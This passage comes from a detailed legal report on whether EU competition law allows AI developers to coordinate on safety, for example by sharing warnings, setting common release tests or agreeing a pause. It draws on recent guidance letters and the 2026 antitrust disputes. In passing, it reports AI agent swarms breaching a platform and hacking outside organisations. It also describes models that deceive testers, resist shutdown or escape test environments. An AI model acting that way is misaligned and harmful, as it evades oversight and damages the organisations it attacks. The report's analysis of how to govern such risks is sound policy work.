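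A change in the law is harder to deal with. When the Commission re-examines an agreement, it may consider new judgments or a change in its own policy, and Ünekbaş adds that the case law lets the Commission override a letter merely because it has changed its legal assessment. The Notice does not specify whether a firm can still rely on the letter in good faith after a judgment that contradicts the letter's reasoning. A cautious developer would assume not and review the agreement after every relevant judgment.

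An unrevoked letter also does not prove that firms are safe. The Commission can modify or revoke a letter where the public interest requires it, but according to another footnote, it need not do so before examining the agreement and imposing fines. The promise in point 25 would still apply to firms that had relied on the letter in good faith, but the developers might get no warning that the Commission had come to doubt their agreement.

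A favourable letter therefore gives good but conditional protection against exposure 1, a Commission fine. It gives less protection against exposure 2, an order to stop, because the Commission must take the letter into account if it investigates but can still prohibit the agreement. Ünekbaş rightly stresses that a firm can lose more from unwinding an expensive project than from a fine. This applies less to a joint testing programme, which would be fairly cheap to end, than to a pause that had already delayed a model for months.

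Guidance letters do not bind national authorities or courts, which may take account of them "as they see fit" (point 27). ETNO had asked the Commission and the national authorities to work closely together so that they would all assess an agreement the same way. The final text allows them to consult one another but does not require them to agree. If a national authority imposed a fine, a developer could rely on *Schenker* to argue that it had received a precise assurance from the Commission. The authority would answer that the developer could see from the Notice that the letter did not bind others.

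Mayer Brown expects national courts to give significant weight to the Commission's analysis. This is plausible because many judges hear few competition cases and would welcome a reasoned opinion from the EU's main enforcer. But a court also hears the other side's evidence. A customer might show that a safety agreement had delayed a model by six months when the applicants had told the Commission to expect two weeks. The judge could then declare the agreement void and award damages, since the Commission's promise covers only its own fines. Under point 24, the EU courts are also free to reject the Commission's view. Against a claim in the United States, a letter would have only whatever persuasive value an American judge might see in it.

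### How much the revision changed

Nine days after the Commission adopted the Notice, Ünekbaş, of the European University Institute, concluded that guidance letters remained an "all-loss, no-gain situation". In his view, most of the text was the same and the changes were largely cosmetic or repeated existing case law. Slaughter and May was also sceptical, noting that several features which may have discouraged firms remained. Bird & Bird saw no radical changes either but took the revision as a sign that the Commission was more willing to help.

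Steinvorth (2022), a lawyer at the firm Noerr, was more hopeful. In *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance*, he thought the Commission had relaxed its criteria somewhat, and gave most weight to its public statement that it wanted to apply more flexible conditions. Mayer Brown was the most optimistic, writing that the procedure could in practice lead to "informal clearance" and give companies considerable comfort. The firm was also offering to help clients apply, so it had a commercial reason to make the Notice sound useful.

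The 2022 Notice supports Steinvorth's view of what the Commission may do. If officials want to answer a question about AI safety, they can now do so even if existing guidance partly covers it, and they can cite the EU's interests and ask a third party for a missing fact. Under the 2004 notice, they could have refused on any of these grounds.

Ünekbaş has the stronger argument about what firms can demand. They have no right to a letter, a deadline or an explanation, and they give the Commission information it can use against them. But "no gain" is too harsh, even on the wording alone. A firm mainly worried about a Commission fine receives a promise it can probably enforce and legal reasoning it can show a judge. The gain is much smaller for a firm that mainly fears damages claims or US lawsuits.

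Much therefore depends on how willing officials are to use their discretion, which can't be determined from the Notice's wording. Steinvorth hoped that they would issue letters more often than in the past. Ünekbaş expected the Commission to report at some point that firms were still reluctant to use the procedure. The Commission issued its first letters under the Notice in July 2025, almost three years after adopting it.

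## The first guidance letters, July 2025, and what followed

On 9 July 2025, the Commission issued its first two guidance letters under the 2022 Notice. One went to four German companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences together, and the other to a port operator that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly with its competitors. The letters are the best evidence so far of how officials use the discretion the Notice gives them, though neither project concerns AI.

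### The carmakers' licensing group

Modern cars connect to mobile networks, so carmakers need licences for the patents on that technology. A patent is "standard essential" if nobody can comply with a standard such as 4G or 5G without using it. These standards involve thousands of patents, as Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, notes in *BMW, Mercedes, Thyssenkrupp and VW can negotiate jointly* (2024). Patent owners often pool their patents and license them as a package. According to Bristows' *Some comfort at last*, the Commission encourages such pools as an efficient solution. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the industrial group Thyssenkrupp wanted to organise the buyers of licences in a similar way, through an Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group that would negotiate terms with patent owners on its members' behalf.

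Such a group risks becoming a buyers' cartel, which pushes down what suppliers earn and may lead them to invest less. Noerr's *The licensing of standard essential patents* reports that nobody in this market had set up a negotiating group before, partly because of concerns about antitrust law. In 2009 the Commission had noted that firms asking for more guidance gave it no concrete examples, and this case is a fairly good one.

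Patent owners also worry about "hold-out", in which a company uses a patented technology but delays paying for it. A carmaker that rejects a steel supplier's price gets no steel, but it can build 5G into its cars before agreeing on a licence. A group of carmakers could therefore reject every offer and wait. Wolters Kluwer's *Buying into Buyer Cartels* argues that this makes a licensing group much closer to a buyers' cartel than to ordinary joint purchasing, especially since there is little to negotiate except the price.

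The four companies first sought reassurance in Germany. On 10 June 2024, the Bundeskartellamt announced that it would tolerate the group's launch. Gleiss Lutz's *FCO allows joint SEP licensing in the automotive industry* lists the conditions: the group could negotiate only over standards that were not specific to cars, patent owners had to be free to refuse to deal with it, and it had to be open to suppliers as well as carmakers.

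After *Tele2 Polska*, a national authority can offer little more than toleration, and some observers thought the German statement was worth little. The patent news site ip fray obtained the letter behind the statement, and its article *German cartel clearance of Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group for SEPs won't matter* (2024) pointed out that the group would exist in name only if patent owners refused to talk to it. Bird & Bird's *Joint purchasing or buyer cartel* criticised the authority for relying on the Commission's guidance on joint purchasing without considering how patent licensing and litigation work, and concluded that the case was probably not the best precedent for other groups.

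In December 2024, the companies asked the Commission as well. The Commission replied that the group raised no concerns under Article 101 if it met four conditions, which the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) sets out:

- The group negotiates licences only for standards that are not specific to the automotive sector.
- Its members together account for no more than 15% of total demand for licences to the relevant patents.
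- Other companies in the sector can join, and negotiations are voluntary.
- Members exchange only information that is objectively necessary, and share no commercially sensitive information with one another.

The Commission drew on its existing approach to joint purchasing. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, buyers that together account for at most 15% of a purchasing market are unlikely to have market power. The first condition makes it possible to stay within this cap. Makers of phones and smart meters also need licences for mobile standards, so carmakers account for only part of the demand. If a standard were used only in cars, the same companies could easily exceed 15%.

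Joint buying can also weaken competition between the buyers when they sell their own products. Rivals that share most of their costs can predict one another's prices and may find it easier to collude. That is unlikely here because the licences cost so little. According to figures in the Commission's letter, which Wolters Kluwer cites, the members' 4G licences came to less than 0.1% of the price of their best-selling cars, or less than €40 on a €40,000 car.

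Wolters Kluwer disputes the Commission's use of the 15% cap. Patent owners can charge carmakers and phone makers different royalties, and neither can resell its licence to the other. Under the Commission's own notice on market definition, such lasting price differences can mean that each type of customer forms a separate market. In a market for licences to carmakers, the group's share would probably be well above 15%.

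This objection is persuasive on bargaining power. A patent owner that earns nothing from carmakers cannot make up the loss by selling more licences to phone makers, who need licences anyway. The objection is weaker on innovation, because if carmakers account for a small part of total demand, patent owners can still expect most of their income from other industries. The disagreement also shows how much a cap depends on the definition of the market. A national court could define the market more narrowly than the Commission did and find that a group restricted competition even though it had kept to the Commission's cap.

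The Commission gave the licensing group a favourable letter even though, as Wolters Kluwer notes, some of the group's main supporters had taken part in a cartel on the recycling of old vehicles or in an earlier German one on steel purchases. Three months before the letter, the Commission had fined 15 car manufacturers and their trade association about €458 million for the recycling cartel.

### Electric equipment for ports

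The other letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator owned by the shipping company Maersk. Ports move containers with large vehicles called straddle and shuttle carriers, most of which run on diesel. Port operators have been reluctant to switch to battery-electric carriers because these cost considerably more, and chargers from one supplier may not work with another supplier's vehicles.

APM Terminals proposed that several operators buy electric carriers together and agree on minimum technical specifications. Pooling part of their future demand would reduce their costs and give manufacturers a better idea of how many carriers to build. Common specifications would make it easier to use one supplier's chargers with another's vehicles.

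The Commission saw no concerns under Article 101 as long as the agreement included safeguards. Its press release, which CDE Almería reproduces as *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*, mentions three of them. Each operator must remain able to buy carriers independently. The agreement must cap how much demand the operators pool, so that they do not gain harmful power over the manufacturers. The operators may exchange competitively sensitive information only where the agreement cannot work without it.

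The limit on sharing information is slightly looser than the one for the licensing group, whose members may not share any commercially sensitive information with each other. Companies that place a joint order have to reveal something about how much they want to buy, whereas a separate body negotiating licences can keep each member's figures to itself. AI developers that plan to exchange test results could expect officials to ask for an intermediary wherever one would work.

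A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) describes the letter as the Commission's first application of its 2023 guidelines to a sustainability agreement. The environmental aim probably helped APM Terminals show that a letter would be in the EU's interest, but the operators still needed the usual safeguards for joint purchasing. Similarly, a good cause will probably help AI developers get an answer more than it will relax the conditions they must meet.

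The Commission's announcement lists only APM Terminals as the applicant, although other operators would take part in the agreement. The promise not to impose fines covers only applicants, so the other operators may have weaker protection. The four members of the licensing group avoided this problem by applying together.

The guidance to APM Terminals is valid for five years and only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

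### How long the letters took

The Commission received both requests in December 2024 and answered them about seven months later. A&L Goodbody considers this reasonably prompt and thinks it might encourage other companies to apply. Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory* also credits the Commission with engaging early and relatively quickly, though it recommends an informal approach to the Commission only in some cases.

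Other companies had to wait until September to read the reasoning. The Commission published the port letter on 3 September, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025), and released the licensing letter the same month. The seven months also exclude any confidential talks before the formal requests. For the licensing group, 13 months passed between the German authority's announcement and the Commission's letter.

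A joint testing programme meant to run for years could tolerate a seven-month wait for an answer. But difficult AI questions may take longer, because the guidelines already had a chapter on joint purchasing when the Commission received these requests, and they have no equivalent chapter on withholding dangerous models.

### The wine producers' special exemption

On 15 July 2025, less than a week after the two letters, the Commission approved an agreement that went much further. Wine producers in the Occitanie region of southern France wanted to set guide prices with their buyers for wine that met organic or "Haute Valeur Environnementale" standards, the latter a French environmental certification. The prices would cover the cost of production plus a profit margin of up to 20%. If a litre cost €1.50 to produce, the guide price could be as high as €1.80.

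The producers had taken on the costs of a higher standard than the law required, but there was too much wine on the market, and many consumers would not pay extra for wine made to that standard. Many of these producers were earning less than conventional growers and might have abandoned the standards or stopped making wine. An AI developer that spends months testing a model can likewise lose customers to a rival that tests less.

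The agreement lasts two years. Vitisphere's *Pays d'Oc to set indicative prices for its organic and HVE-certified wines* (2025) explains that the guide prices were not binding. Competitors that recommend prices to the market would ordinarily risk a serious cartel case even if those prices are not binding. The Commission could approve the agreement because Article 210a of the EU's regulation on agricultural markets exempts agreements that aim for a higher sustainability standard than EU or national law requires. Any restriction of competition must be indispensable to reaching that standard.

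Clark Hill's *French wine sustainability agreement approved* calls this exemption, which dates from December 2021, significantly more permissive than the general rules. Slaughter and May's *EC issues first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* contrasts it with Article 101(3), which requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. A plan to raise wine prices might well have failed that requirement.

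Article 210a also sets a deadline for the Commission, which the 2022 Notice does not. Producers can ask for an opinion, and the Commission must reply within four months of receiving a complete request. The wine producers applied on 25 March and received their answer in under four months.

AI developers cannot use this exemption and would have difficulty obtaining a similar one, because AI lacks the special status that the EU treaty gives agriculture. The treaty lets the European Parliament and the Council decide how far the competition rules apply to agriculture. They have continued to use that power, agreeing on a further exclusion for guide prices for wine.

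### The American investigation

US officials objected to the licensing letter. Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had called it "concerning and unusual" by October 2025, according to ip fray's *U.S. deputy antitrust chief* (2026). MLex (2026) reported in March that the department was investigating all four companies' licensing practices out of concern that the group might involve collusion and violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

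According to MLex, the department sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence, in late December 2025 and early 2026. BMW said it had received a voluntary request for information and had replied. It also said that the group "has never been implemented" and that it had been assessing with other international companies how such groups could operate lawfully. The group was still not operating eight months after the Commission's favourable letter and 21 months after the favourable German statement.

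The companies cannot count on a US court to weigh the benefits of their group. In 2019, the Justice Department intervened in a case about radio stations that negotiated music royalties jointly. It told the court that the stations' organisation was wrong to argue that the rule of reason applied to allegations that it was a buyers' cartel. The department took no position on whether the allegations were true, and the parties later settled. If a court took the department's approach to the carmakers, it might never consider the savings that the Commission accepted as legitimate.

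An opinion article in Fortune (2026) accused the group of aiming to become the only buyer in Europe. This accusation is hard to reconcile with a cap of 15% of demand, unless the market is defined as narrowly as Wolters Kluwer proposes. The article's prediction that US enforcement could stop the group is more plausible, because carmakers and patent owners usually negotiate worldwide licences. Wolters Kluwer also expects such groups to struggle if major authorities outside the EU regard them as disguised cartels.

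Linsey McCallum, a senior Commission official, defended the Commission's letter at a conference in Washington, saying "we know a buyers' cartel when we see it" (Hirst 2026, *German carmakers' cooperation on licensing backed by EU antitrust official*). In response to the suggestion that the Commission was favouring European industry, she pointed out that its largest cartel fines had been in the car sector. She also praised the companies for consulting authorities around the world. MLex reported that Kallay confirmed the same month that the Justice Department was discussing the matter with the Commission.

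The investigation shows that companies can face action outside the EU (exposure 5) even after a favourable letter, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing. BMW said the Justice Department already knew of the plan, so the letter did not reveal it. The risk would be greater for the leading AI developers, most of which are American.

### From a letter to a general rule

Volkswagen wanted a safe harbour for companies that need patent licences, as well as a letter for its own group. Ten days after the German authority's announcement, it registered this as a lobbying aim, which the German Bundestag lists as *Freistellung für Patent-Lizenznehmer-Plattformen bzw. Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2024). Existing EU guidelines offered a safe harbour to platforms through which patent owners grant licences, and Volkswagen suggested the EU rules on technology transfer as one possible place for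 a similar provision.

The Commission was already revising those rules, a block exemption and guidelines for licences of patents and other technology. In September 2025, it published draft guidelines with a chapter on licensing negotiation groups. The draft used the same cap of 15% of demand and prohibited coordinated hold-out. In November, the Commission tested several of its proposals, including those on negotiation groups, at a meeting with more than 80 stakeholders.

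AllMind's *The EU just blessed a car industry patent cartel* reports that the final guidelines, which it dates to 16 April 2026, also accept licensing groups. The general rules thus came to cover the question about 16 months after four companies raised it in December 2024.

General guidelines are more useful to the wider industry than the letter, because companies that did not apply for the letter can also rely on them. But national enforcement remains a risk. Wolters Kluwer expects that a patent owner might complain to its national authority instead of the Commission, which has already taken the other side. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice, which might reject the Commission's approach.

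AI developers could hope for the same progression, from a letter on joint testing to a chapter that covers everyone. But the carmakers were fortunate that the technology transfer rules were due for renewal. The obvious place for a chapter on AI safety, by contrast, is the Horizontal Guidelines, which the Commission last revised in 2023.

By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported a third guidance letter, or a revocation or court challenge affecting the first two. No one had reported a refusal either, but the Notice does not require the Commission to publish refusals, so some requests may have failed unnoticed. Two letters in more than four years suggest that either few firms apply or few succeed. The Commission has also engaged with whole industries outside the guidance letter process. In April 2025, it began asking companies about competition law and the supply of critical raw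 materials, and in December 2025 it held a workshop on how they could cooperate lawfully.

### What the approved projects have in common

Both letters concern what companies buy. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment* describes the projects as open, voluntary, and limited to upstream negotiating and purchasing. Carmakers remain free to decide which cars to build and what to charge for them. Port operators can keep buying carriers on their own, and the Commission's announcement does not require them to stop buying diesel ones.

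AI developers could design some safety projects along these lines, such as jointly buying secure computing equipment for testing dangerous capabilities or agreeing on technical specifications for giving outside testers access to their models. Each developer could still buy its own equipment and decide for itself what to release. A&L Goodbody names AI among the sectors whose businesses might now seek similar guidance, and its optimism seems justified for projects of this kind.

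The letters are much weaker precedents for common safety thresholds and pauses, which limit what developers sell or build. In its announcements, the Commission did not discuss how to weigh such a restriction against a public benefit. It had little need to, because it considered that the projects raised no concerns with the safeguards in place. The wine opinion comes closest to approving coordination on what competitors sell, but it depended on a law written for farming.

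Voluntary participation is also harder to combine with a safety threshold than with joint purchasing, because a developer that ignores the threshold can release the kind of model that the others agreed to hold back. A port operator that buys its own carriers does not prevent the others from using theirs.

The caps create a similar difficulty for a pause. A purchasing group can save its members money even with a small share of the market, which makes the Commission more comfortable with it. A pause needs nearly all the leading developers to take part, and a group that large would have the market power the caps are meant to prevent.

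## AI developers ask for antitrust cover, 2021 to 2026

No AI developer has publicly asked the European Commission for a guidance letter on a safety agreement. Developers have raised the question with the US government instead. Anthropic asked it for guidance in 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive asked for a waiver in September 2026. The first detailed study of the problem, however, concerned EU law and included advice that companies could follow without seeking permission.

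### Designing agreements to fit Article 101

In 2021, Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed. Hua is a competition lawyer, and Belfield researches catastrophic risk at Cambridge.

Two of the fourteen are long-term commitments that companies would ideally sign now but act on only when AI was transforming society on the scale of the industrial revolution. One is OpenAI's Assist Clause, the pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead. The other is the Windfall Clause, under which a company would give up a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The remaining twelve are meant to build trust in the meantime, for example by having companies monitor one another, exchange information or set common standards.

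The Assist Clause is the hardest to reconcile with Article 101, because a company that honoured it would effectively shut down or fundamentally change its business. Hua and Belfield devote about 27 pages to it and only seven to the Windfall Clause, which leaves companies competing and changes what they do with the proceeds. They also give long chapters to information exchange and standard-setting, because the legality of both depends heavily on the details.

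Hua and Belfield suggest that companies reduce the risk either by redesigning an agreement so that it falls outside the prohibition in Article 101(1) or by showing that it qualifies for exemption under Article 101(3). Redesign is usually safer, since a firm must prove that the exemption applies. For example, developers that share incident reports can leave out release dates and still warn one another. The Assist Clause can't be redesigned so easily because its purpose is to end competition, so its parties would probably need the exemption. They would also have to check the rules on mergers and abuse of dominance, which apply in addition to Article 101.

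Hua and Belfield's advice works within existing competition law. They assume that both the law and safety cooperation are worth keeping, and they do not consider whether the law does AI safety more good than harm. This was practical in 2021, when the Commission had yet to issue a guidance letter. The approach works well for incident reports and testing methods but is much less useful to developers that want to agree on a pause.

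### Changing the rules in the United States

In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Anthropic made a fairly modest request that regulators explain what safety coordination existing antitrust laws allowed. Felstead surveyed possible reforms in November 2025 and presented four of them in a shorter article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

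The most ambitious of the four reforms is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act encourages joint research by guaranteeing that courts will weigh its benefits under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, much as the EU's block exemption for research and development does. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions where they demonstrably reduce a risk, provided they are transparent, limited in time and open to review. This change would help a coordinated pause more than the other three.

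Congress could also extend its 2015 cybersecurity exemption, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Felstead thinks some sharing between AI developers may already qualify. A warning that a model can break into hospital software could plausibly qualify, but a warning that a model deceives its testers probably would not unless Congress added AI risks to the law.

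The other two reforms need no legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reissue their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. Developers in the EU are somewhat better off because the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines are still in force, although they contain nothing specific to AI safety.

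Finally, developers could ask the Justice Department for a "Business Review" of a particular plan. This is the closest American equivalent to a guidance letter. Felstead considers it more onerous for companies than general guidelines, but suggests that the department could encourage them to apply. The Commission could likewise invite developers to request guidance letters under the 2022 Notice, which would reassure them that officials were willing to look at the question.

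None of these reforms would protect a developer from Article 101. Even if Congress exempted a pause, the Commission could still investigate the parties for delaying models they would otherwise have sold in Europe, and European customers could still sue them.

By mid-2026, Anthropic was considering a more restrictive kind of agreement. An essay from its Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement (AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help) raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

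### One week in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, but he was not calling for a stop. He was most worried about AI agents working together. A swarm of them had already breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he warned that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

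Amodei made a commitment and a request, which raise different legal questions. He committed to letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. A company can do this without an agreement with rivals. If the same evaluators also worked at a competitor, they would have to keep each company's release plans from the other.

Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for those talks. His essay did not mention Europe, though Anthropic sells its models there.

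OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, posted "Dario is right." But two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

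Altman is right that companies need no permission under the EU's system of self-assessment. This is a good reason for them to start exchanging test methods now, but relying on it to coordinate the pace of development would be much riskier.

On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists this meeting among her AI initiatives, along with cooperation with other countries on evaluating models, but includes no measure on competition law.

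In Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026), Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute noted how direct she had been about the risks, but still saw no clear red lines or independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

The speech encouraged developers but gave them no legal protection. In 2020, the competition department sent its first comfort letter six days after two commissioners called on drug manufacturers to cooperate, but no published letter has followed von der Leyen's invitation. The 2021 vaccine event is an even closer precedent, because the Commission hosted it and the organisers still asked whether it complied with Article 101. Developers invited to discuss the pace of AI would be wise to ask the same question before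 they attend.

### The lawsuit of 18 September

Two days after the speech, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* subscribe to the companies' chatbots. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

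Their case rests almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Stan notes that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses and do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

The lack of documents may seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case. In *Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Several executives who fear the same danger could each call for a slowdown without agreeing on anything. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that three of the companies were working together, but cooperation on safety does not establish that they agreed to improve their products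 more slowly.

The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They add that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. For other developers, this use of the waiver request is the most worrying part of the complaint, because if courts accept the reasoning, a company that openly asks for legal cover and then goes ahead without it will be worse off than one that never asked.

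A similar argument is possible in Europe. The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines say that a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice, but they do not rule this out if competitors respond with announcements of their own. After *Schenker*, a company whose chief executive has publicly called coordination an antitrust problem would struggle to claim later that it was unaware of any harm to competition. European claimants would still have to prove that the companies coordinated their conduct.

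### Exemption or guidance

Some commentators question whether developers need an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing procedures already leave room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks without one.

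Felstead regards guidance from regulators as a more immediate solution than new legislation. Guidance would suit developers that want to share warnings or test methods, because they mainly need to know where the limits are. An exemption matters more for a pause, because clear guidance on the existing law on output restrictions might only confirm that the developers' plan was illegal. Amodei's request falls somewhere in between, since he asked for permission to hold certain safety conversations and did not present a draft agreement to limit output. But conversations about pace could easily lead to such an agreement, and a waiver for talks would not necessarily cover what the companies decided in them.

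### What the Commission has said, and who has asked it

Neither Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, nor the competition department has publicly explained how Article 101 applies to safety agreements between AI developers. The nearest thing to a statement came on 17 September, the day after von der Leyen's speech, when the EU's antitrust chief presented competition as reducing the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

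The European remark is in tension with the president's offer to support pacing but does not contradict it, because an enforcer can value competition in general and still approve a narrow safety agreement. However, an official who sees competition itself as a safeguard is likely to want strong evidence before allowing the leading developers to slow down together.

The Commission's recent concerns about competition in AI have mostly been about market power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes European regulators examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other chipmakers after buying it for almost $13 billion. Officials who worry that a few companies will control AI would have reason to look closely at an agreement among leading developers, especially if it made it harder for smaller ones to compete.

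Constantin wrote on 12 September that since 2004 the European Commission had granted no clearance of the kind Amodei wanted, and that nobody had asked it to. The first claim is true of individual exemptions, which ended when the notification system did. But Constantin overlooks the two guidance letters of 2025 and the Commission's unused power under Article 10 to declare an agreement lawful. Developers can therefore ask the Commission for guidance, though they cannot require it to answer.

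As of early December, no developer had publicly requested EU guidance on a safety agreement. One may have done so confidentially under the 2022 Notice, but Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed pacing so openly that it would be somewhat surprising if they had kept a formal European request secret.

AI developers have understandable reasons to seek antitrust cover in the United States first. Most of the leading developers are based there, and American plaintiffs can claim triple damages. The carmakers' experience also shows that a favourable letter from Brussels does not prevent an American investigation. But developers still need an answer from the European authorities.

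### What the AI Act changes

EU law already requires some of what Amodei proposed. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Constantin notes that the EU did not change these duties when it simplified its AI rules in the summer of 2026.

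Developers can comply with the AI Act without coordinating with their rivals. Each tests its own model and reports incidents to the AI Office, and can worry less about a competitor skipping the same precautions. Felstead recognises that the Act raises the minimum standard of safety across the industry in this way. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it used this power against several models with the same dangerous capability, it could achieve part of the purpose of a coordinated pause without any contract between the developers.

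In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules do not apply to conduct that national legislation requires, but do apply where the legislation leaves companies a choice. By the same reasoning, a developer could use the AI Act to defend a safety test that the Act required, but not a promise to its rivals to delay every model by three months, which the Act does not require.

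The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, each company decides and justifies which level of risk it considers acceptable, so two signatories can choose different thresholds and both comply. If they met privately and agreed on a single threshold above which neither would release a model, that would be their own agreement, and signing the code would not protect them. According to Recital 45 of the Act, the Act does not affect practices that competition law prohibits.

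The Act may also not cover some of the work that most concerns developers. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). If the Act does not cover such models, developers will have to rely more on voluntary cooperation to control them before release, and on their own judgement of what Article 101 allows.

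## Three AI safety agreements tested against each route

Suppose four AI developers, each with a turnover of about €20 billion, together supply 70% of the advanced models that businesses buy in the EU, and are considering three agreements.

- Agreement A (warnings): when a developer finds that one of its models deceives testers, resists being shut down or escapes from a test environment, it tells the other three within 72 hours and explains how to reproduce the behaviour. Each developer decides for itself how to respond.
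- Agreement B (release test): all four test every new model for the ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and none of them releases a model that fails.
- Agreement C (pause): for six months, none of the four trains a model that needs more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Real developers want similar things. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that ten days before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already arguing for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. Leading companies also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

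The four developers would apply for a guidance letter together. If they filed a complete request in January 2027 and officials worked as fast as they did in 2025, they would have an answer in August.

A US lawsuit such as *Buist v. Anthropic* would not prevent the Commission from answering, because only proceedings within the EU normally block a request.

### Agreement A: warnings about dangerous behaviour

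The developers would mainly struggle to show that their question is novel, because officials might reply that the Horizontal Guidelines already cover it. They would do better to ask how much a warning may reveal about an unreleased model. Rivals need instructions for reproducing the behaviour, but could work out from them what the model can do and perhaps how soon it will be ready. The guidelines do not explain whether a safety purpose makes such disclosures acceptable.

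The other conditions should be easy to meet. The developers could cite the AI Act to show the EU's interest, and a written protocol would show that the plans are sufficiently advanced.

The request would have to include the protocol, the names of the teams that send and receive warnings, market shares and probably some examples of real warnings. Without them, officials could not judge what rivals learn from a warning.

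Judging by the 2025 letters, the Commission would probably want an intermediary to remove the model's name, its release date and any details of training methods that the recipients do not need. It would also want records, a ban on discussing how each developer will respond, and membership open to any company that can keep the information secure. According to Steptoe, the Commission emphasised that the environmental goals in the port operators' case were credible and quantifiable. The four developers could also offer figures, such as how many warnings led to a repair and how quickly.

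An answer in August would be far too late for a flaw discovered in January, but the agreement is meant to last for years. The developers could start immediately by exchanging warnings about released models, which the guidelines support fairly well, and wait for a letter before sharing details of unreleased ones.

The Commission could realistically issue an ad hoc comfort letter after a serious incident, especially if the AI Office had asked for the exchange. A finding of inapplicability under Article 10 is not realistic, because the Commission has never made one and an agreement so close to what the guidelines already permit would not justify the first.

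### Agreement B: a common release test

The release test raises the clearest novel question of the three. The guidelines cover voluntary standards, but this one binds its members.

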